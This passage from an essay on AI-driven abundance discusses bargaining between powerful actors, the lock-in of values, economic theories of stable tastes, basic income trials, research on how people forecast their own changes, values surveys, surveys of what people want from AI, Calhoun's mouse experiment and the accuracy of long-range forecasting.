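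Wealth should make such bargains easier, because people who have plenty gain little from taking more. Suppose two rulers each have $10,000 and satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. If one attacks, the winner roughly doubles their wealth and the loser is left with $1,000. Winning raises satisfaction by ln 2, or 0.69, and losing lowers it by ln 10, or 2.30, so attacking makes sense only with at least a 77% chance of victory. If each starts with $10 million and the loser is still left with $1,000, the required chance is 93%.

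The calculation fails for rulers whose wants never fade, such as the galaxy collectors in MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument. Rulers also need to trust one another. One proposal is for rivals to jointly build robots to enforce their treaties. But in a 2015 programming contest, entrants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that secretly cheated while looking honest to expert judges. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead.

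Easy defence would make agreement unnecessary. Before ships could cross the Bay of Bengal reliably, the sea protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farmers who would otherwise have displaced them. Great distances might protect settlements in space in the same way. A group could compete ruthlessly until it had a safe refuge and then live as it wished, unless centuries of competition had changed its values. Today the islanders of North Sentinel keep their way of life mainly because India bans visits, so they depend on a powerful neighbour's goodwill, as unemployed citizens might depend on their government's.

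The most complete way to stop selection is to lock in a decision early. Human values drift partly because people die and their successors disagree with them. AI systems need not age, could store detailed goals with almost no copying errors, and could return to an earlier version if their goals changed. If such systems enforced the law everywhere, they could keep birth rates, property rules or the treatment of digital minds fixed for as long as the systems lasted.

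That would end the competition, but it would also preserve any mistake. A world government could be a tyranny, and the economist Bryan Caplan has pointed out that its subjects would have no freer countries nearby where they could see a better life. MacAskill's proposal to keep many possibilities open is partly an attempt to avoid locking in mistakes, but it also leaves some room for selection.

Lock-in also raises the question of bargaining power again, because the people with influence when it happens would decide for everyone who came later. Assadi counts humanity as having chosen its future if any group of humans, however small, sets the machines' goals. But people who had no say, such as a rice farmer in Bihar, might see little difference between that future and one that nobody chose.

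## Can present behaviour predict life under abundance?

Anyone who locks in a decision for later generations has to guess what they will want, and the only evidence is how people live now or lived in the past. Altman, Imas and Collier all assume that today's wants will persist after scarcity ends. Two Chicago economists made the best-known argument for this assumption.

### Stable tastes and changing prices

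In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that tastes are stable over time and the same for everyone. When behaviour changes, they argued, economists should look for a change in incomes or prices, where "price" includes the time and skill that something takes.

Someone who listens to a lot of Bach comes to want more of it. Stigler and Becker attribute this to practice rather than a change of taste. They say she always wanted to enjoy music, and she now seeks more of that enjoyment because practice lets her get more from each hour. Heroin has the opposite effect, since each dose makes the next one less effective, and a user may take more of the drug while getting less euphoria.

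On this account, abundance could change how people live without changing their tastes. Free time would make it easier to learn to enjoy Bach, and the young would have the most reason to learn because they would have the most years left to enjoy it. The first generation might watch television while its grandchildren played string quartets, even though both had the same tastes.

The argument is less encouraging about status. Stigler and Becker treat a person's social distinction as the sum of what he gets from his surroundings, D, and what he adds by spending on such things as clothes and parties, h. Suppose a man has an income of I and wants distinction worth a fifth of I and D together. He spends:

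h = 0.2(I + D) − D

With an income of £100 and a D of £10, he spends £12. If only his income doubles, he spends £32. If his neighbours' incomes double too, they dress better, and he benefits less from his surroundings. If D falls to £5 as a result, he spends £36, three times the original £12 on twice the income. The numbers are invented, but the result matches Stigler and Becker's conclusion that people in rich countries will pay more attention to fashion than people in poor ones, even if their tastes are identical.

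Some wants have certainly lasted. In a letter from about 1750 BC, a Babylonian schoolboy, Iddin-Sin, complained to his mother that his clothes got worse every year, while the son of one of his father's assistants had two new outfits. The anthropologist James Woodburn reported in the 1960s that Hadza men in Tanzania, who lived by hunting and owned very little, spent much of the dry season gambling for arrows. In a 2016 analysis of 33 non-industrial societies, Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi found that men of higher status had more children, whether they lived by foraging, herding or farming. The desires for rank, family and play have survived the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and they would probably survive transformative AI too.

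But this forecast is safe partly because it is so general. A duke quarrelling over a hat and an amateur cellist practising for a concert may both want respect, but a future full of such quarrels would be very different from one full of amateur concerts. Stigler and Becker also admit that nobody can prove their claim directly. An economist can nearly always find some hidden price that changed before people's behaviour did, but a forecaster has to know in advance which pleasures will become cheap.

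### From $12,000 a year to $100,000

The American trial that paid people $1,000 a month shows how hard it is to predict life under abundance from present behaviour. Recipients worked 1.3 or 1.4 hours a week less than the control group, depending on the version of the paper. If 1.3 hours is right and the effect grows in proportion to the payment, $100,000 a year would cut work by about 11 hours a week (1.3 × 100,000 / 12,000).

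The effect may not grow in proportion, though. The $12,000 raised the average household's income by about 40%, but $100,000 would more than quadruple it. At least three patterns fit the one result that researchers have:

| How people respond to the payment | Fall in weekly work at $12,000 | Fall in weekly work at $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to its size | 1.3 hours | 11 hours |
| In proportion to the rise in the logarithm of household income | 1.3 hours | 6 hours |
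| Slightly at first, then sharply once they can live on it | 1.3 hours | Perhaps 20 hours |

The last figure assumes that half of the people with 40-hour jobs would give them up.

Even a curve that correctly describes present behaviour might not apply under abundance. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas objected that forecasters measured how people behaved under one policy and assumed they would behave the same way under another. People act on what they expect to happen, so a new policy can change how they behave.

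One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. A firm that expects the credit to last can wait, but a firm that expects it to vanish next year will hurry to buy now. In his model, switching the credit on raises the amount of equipment firms want by an amount proportional to:

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital, d is the share of a machine that wears out each year, p is the chance that a credit now in force continues next year, and q is the chance that the government introduces one if there is none. Lucas sets r at 0.14 and d at 0.15. If firms never expected the credit but believe it is permanent, p is 1 and q is 0, and the formula gives 0.29. If credits last one year and return after an average of five years without one, p is 0 and q is 0.2, and the formula gives 1.31. The temporary credit has 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one because firms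 expect to lose it.

The payments in the American trial were also temporary. Each recipient got $36,000 over three years and spent nearly all of it as it arrived, so few of them can have been planning decades ahead. If they had all spread the money over 40 years, the trial would have measured the response to a permanent $900 a year. If that response grew in proportion to the payment, a permanent $100,000 a year would cut work by 144 of the 168 hours in a week, which is absurd. But it is hard to say how much more recipients would have changed their lives if they had expected the money to last.

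Rejecting the straight-line extrapolation is also risky. Someone who ignores the trial still has to predict something, and will probably rely on a hunch about human nature formed in the same wage-based economy. The extrapolation at least gets the direction right for most of the evidence. Lottery winners and families in the 1970s trials also worked less when they had more money, and most didn't stop working.

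Lucas himself thought economists could predict how people would respond to a rule they understood, by working from people's aims and expectations instead of their past habits. He was much less hopeful about predicting responses to new and improvised policies. His approach also requires people's aims to stay the same when the rules change, which Stigler and Becker assume and several philosophers doubt.

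### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in a 2014 book that people cannot choose some experiences rationally in the usual way because those experiences would change them too much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that such an experience teaches people what it is like, which they can learn only by having it, and changes their main preferences and goals. Falling in love for the first time can have both effects.

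Paul's best-known example is having a child. A childless woman can't work out how much she would like being a mother, because she doesn't know what motherhood is like and it may change what she likes. Someone who has always had to earn a living may be in the same position when she imagines no longer having to.

According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Transformative Experience*, Paul advises asking whether you want to discover what the new life is like, whether or not it turns out to be pleasant. A society could choose abundance for that reason and still not know beforehand how its members would spend their time.

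A forecaster has an easier task than a woman deciding whether to have a child, because he only needs to predict behaviour. A midwife with no children can tell a couple that they will sleep less and go out less, and she will usually be right because she has watched hundreds of couples become parents. Nobody has yet observed a society whose members grew up with abundance. Lottery winners and pensioners are imperfect evidence, since most of them grew up expecting to work.

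### Sour grapes

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster argued that people often stop wanting what they can't have, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He used this to criticise the idea that a society is good if people get what they want, because a bad society may have taught them to want little. He also pointed out that English villagers who moved to industrial towns might have had more than before but been less satisfied, because their wants rose faster than their wages.

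Suppose a bus driver says that he would be bored without his job. He may be right, or he may have come to like the job because he has to keep driving until he is 67. If many people like their work for the same reason, they could stop liking it soon after they no longer need to work.

The lottery studies are a good reply, because the winners could afford to stop working and most of them didn't. Some philosophers also reply that a want can be sensible even if a person's circumstances shaped it. A woman who goes deaf and comes to love painting needn't be fooling herself, especially if she knows how her interest began and is still glad of it.

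People would presumably adapt to abundance too, even if nobody deliberately edited their minds, so most would probably come to like it. Elster's argument doesn't establish whether they would come to like restoring church organs or watching short videos.

### How well people foresee their own changes

*The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) found that people expect to change too little, so a forecaster can't simply ask them how they will change. Across six studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68, some reported how much they had changed over the past ten years and others predicted how much they would change over the next ten. This design allowed comparisons between the change 30-year-olds expected in their thirties and the change 40-year-olds remembered from theirs.

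At every age, people remembered their personalities, values and favourite things changing more over the past decade than people ten years younger expected theirs to change over the next. In another of the studies, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time. Others said they would pay an average of $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play within the week.

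Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study by Quoidbach and colleagues relied on memory and that data on real change would be more convincing. Quoidbach and colleagues had partly addressed this by comparing their results with a survey that measured the personalities of 3,808 other Americans twice, about nine years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, the people in that survey scored 0.52. Participants recalling their past personalities scored 0.51, and those predicting their future ones scored 0.65, so memory seemed about right and the predictions seemed to understate change.

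The same American survey also asked people to predict their future satisfaction with life, and two teams drew opposite conclusions from the answers. *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) reported that 38% of people correctly predicted how much their satisfaction would change, 26% expected too much change and only 36% expected too little. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reported that people underestimated the average size of the change. By Busseri and Harris's own calculation, people expected an average change of 0.82 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the actual change averaged 0.97.

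Quoidbach and colleagues compare people to the lifts in a skyscraper. Each lift goes up and down, but their average height stays much the same. Busseri and Harris reply that the direction of each person's change matters. People in their thirties to fifties overestimated how much their lives would improve, and people in their seventies overestimated how much theirs would decline.

A smaller study suggests that both teams are partly right. Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017), in *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, followed 155 students for a year and 203 new graduates for four months. People underestimated how much they would change, mainly because they overlooked that they might get worse. The students whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of about 4 points out of 100, but their scores dropped by an average of 12.

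Some of the illusion may be measurement noise. If a woman is exactly as satisfied as she was nine years ago but answers 7 the first time and 8 the second, researchers record a change that nobody could have predicted. A gap of 0.15 points is small enough that such noise could explain part of it.

The lifts are also less of a problem for predicting a society than a person. If half the population becomes more sociable and half less, dinner parties will be about as common as before. Individual changes add up only when something pushes most people in the same direction, as abundance might.

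### How values change as countries get richer

The World Values Survey, which has measured people's beliefs in about a hundred countries since 1981, shows that wealth and values tend to change together. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who led the survey for many years, used a question he had first tried in western Europe in the early 1970s. He asked people to choose their country's two most important goals from four: keeping order, fighting rising prices, giving people more say in government, and protecting free speech. He called those who chose the first two "materialists" and those who chose the last two "postmaterialists".

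In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in the six western European countries that Inglehart studied. By 2006 there were slightly more postmaterialists. Inglehart thought people put most value on whatever was scarce when they were young, so a society's values change mainly as older generations die. If he was right, the first adults to live with abundance would keep many of the values they formed under scarcity, and their grandchildren would be a better test of how people live under abundance.

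In 2000, Inglehart and Wayne Baker compared 65 societies and found that people in richer ones were generally more trusting and tolerant and cared more about expressing themselves. This is encouraging for anyone hoping for an enlightened society. But they also found that a country's religious and political history had a lasting effect, so countries with similar incomes could have quite different values.

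Other evidence is less favourable. Harold Clarke and colleagues showed in 1999 that replacing "rising prices" with "unemployment" in Inglehart's question greatly reduced the number of apparent postmaterialists. Some people counted as postmaterialists had evidently been worried about the economy, but not about inflation. Kuwait and Qatar are among the richest places in the survey, yet their citizens answer much more like people in poorer Arab countries than like Swedes. They got rich from oil, without the long spread of factories, offices and schools that changed Sweden, and money from AI might arrive in a similar way.

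American students moved in nearly the opposite direction from Inglehart's Europeans. In the late 1960s, more than 80% of first-year students told a national survey that developing a meaningful philosophy of life was very important, and fewer than half said the same of being very well off. By the 2010s the two figures had roughly swapped, although the country was far richer. Degrees had become much more expensive and competition for good jobs had increased, so students may have been responding to insecurity. If so, a secure income might reverse the change, but a rise in average income might not if people still feared falling behind.

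### What people say they want from AI

In December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries told an AI interviewer what they would have AI do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that the most common main wish, at 19%, was to do better work. Another 9% wanted to build a business, 11% wanted time for family, friends and leisure, 8% wanted to learn and 6% wanted to create things. People often expressed a different wish when asked follow-up questions, so someone who first asked for help with emails might turn out to want evenings with her family.

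Records of how people use AI partly match the interviews. In 2025, Aaron Chatterji and colleagues published an analysis of more than a million ChatGPT messages. About a tenth of the messages asked for tutoring or teaching, so at least some people act on their wish to learn. Only about 2% concerned relationships or personal reflection. More than 70% were unrelated to work, although work was the most common wish in the interviews.

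People's descriptions of their own habits are less reliable. When Anthropic interviewed 1,250 professionals, 65% described AI mainly as something that helped them with tasks, and 35% as something that did tasks for them. The company's records of real conversations showed an almost even split. The gap may be partly because the two groups were different people, and partly because someone who rewrites an AI's draft in another program appears in the records to have handed over the whole job. People may also like to think they are more in charge than they are.

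The widest gap concerns free time. Half of the people in the 81,000 interviews mentioned saving time as a benefit, while 18% said that the savings were partly an illusion. A French freelancer complained of having to run faster and faster to stay in place. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and reported in 2025 that over 80% of those who saved time with AI used that time for other work, while fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Few employees can go home when they finish early, so this doesn't show that the Danes preferred work to leisure.

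Everyone in the 81,000 interviews used Claude, and Claude sorted their answers, giving each person one main wish. Other people seem to share some of their hopes. Anthropic also surveyed Americans in general and found them eager for the benefits of AI but afraid of disruption. Only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used.

A bigger problem for forecasting is that people described improvements to their current lives. A nurse who wants less paperwork so that she can talk to patients' families has told us what she values in her job, but we can't tell from her answer what she would do if there were no job.

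### A colony of mice

People who think abundance would ruin us often cite an experiment by John B. Calhoun, a researcher at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In July 1968 he put four pairs of mice into Universe 25, a metal enclosure about 2.6 metres square with walls 1.4 metres high. The mice had unlimited food and water, 256 nesting boxes, and no predators.

At first the population doubled about every 55 days. It reached 620 after 315 days, then grew more slowly and peaked at 2,200 on day 560. By then, many males had stopped competing for territory and some attacked one another for no obvious reason. Mothers abandoned or injured their young. Another group of males, whom Calhoun called "the beautiful ones", did little except eat, sleep and groom themselves. No mouse born after day 600 survived. By June 1972 only 122 were left, all of them either too old to breed or uninterested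 in breeding, and the colony later died out.

The mice had plenty of food but a severe shortage of space. At the peak there were more than 300 for every square metre of floor, although many lived in boxes along the walls. Young mice in the wild leave when a place fills up, but these couldn't. They were also an inbred laboratory strain, all descended from eight animals.

Calhoun thought too many mice had survived to adulthood for the number of social positions available, so the young ones faced constant fights and never learned normal behaviour. He didn't blame idleness. The historians Edmund Ramsden and Jon Adams described in 2009 how journalists and novelists turned his work into a warning that cities were doomed. Calhoun was more hopeful, and spent much of his career looking for ways that animals and people could live well at high densities.

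In the early 1970s, the psychologist Jonathan Freedman tested how crowding affects people by putting groups of them in small rooms for several hours. They did about as well on various tasks as people with more space. The experiments were too short to show what a lifetime of crowding would do, but they gave psychologists good reason to doubt that people would respond as the rodents had.

Some writers compare the mice to rich countries with falling birth rates. Crowding can't be the common cause, because Finland is one of Europe's most sparsely populated countries and its women have about 1.3 children each. A better experiment on abundance would have given the mice unlimited food, plenty of room and a way to leave. Even that experiment would not capture people's ability to respond to problems by forming clubs or passing laws.

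### Forecasts that have come due

The record of long-range forecasting is patchy. In 2019, Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found very little he could learn from. Most of the old forecasts were too vague to check, gave no probabilities, or came from people who may not have been trying to be accurate.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected tens of thousands of political and economic forecasts, mostly for the next few years, from 284 experts. He reported in 2005 that the experts did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. He and his colleagues later checked forecasts for up to 25 years ahead and found that specialists had done better than other experts at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change.

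Science fiction writers have done surprisingly well by comparison. In 2022, the forecasting consultancy Arb Research judged that Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke had been right nearly half the time and Robert Heinlein about a third. The blogger Dan Luu checked a different set of futurists more strictly and found that most were right less than 10% of the time. The scores depend heavily on how much credit a judge gives vague predictions.

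Forecasts of large, slowly changing totals have often been accurate. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.3 billion in 2000, and the actual figure was about 6.1 billion. Forecasters have had more trouble with sudden changes in how people live. American demographers of the 1930s expected their country's population to level off and did not foresee the baby boom.

*The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, made forecasts about both technology and leisure. It listed a hundred technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that fewer than half had arrived in time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications had. The book also described a future America in which people worked 1,100 hours a year, with four-day weeks and thirteen weeks of holiday. American workers in 2000 averaged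 about 1,800 hours. Keynes had made much the same mistake in 1930, and by 1967 the American working week had barely changed in twenty years.
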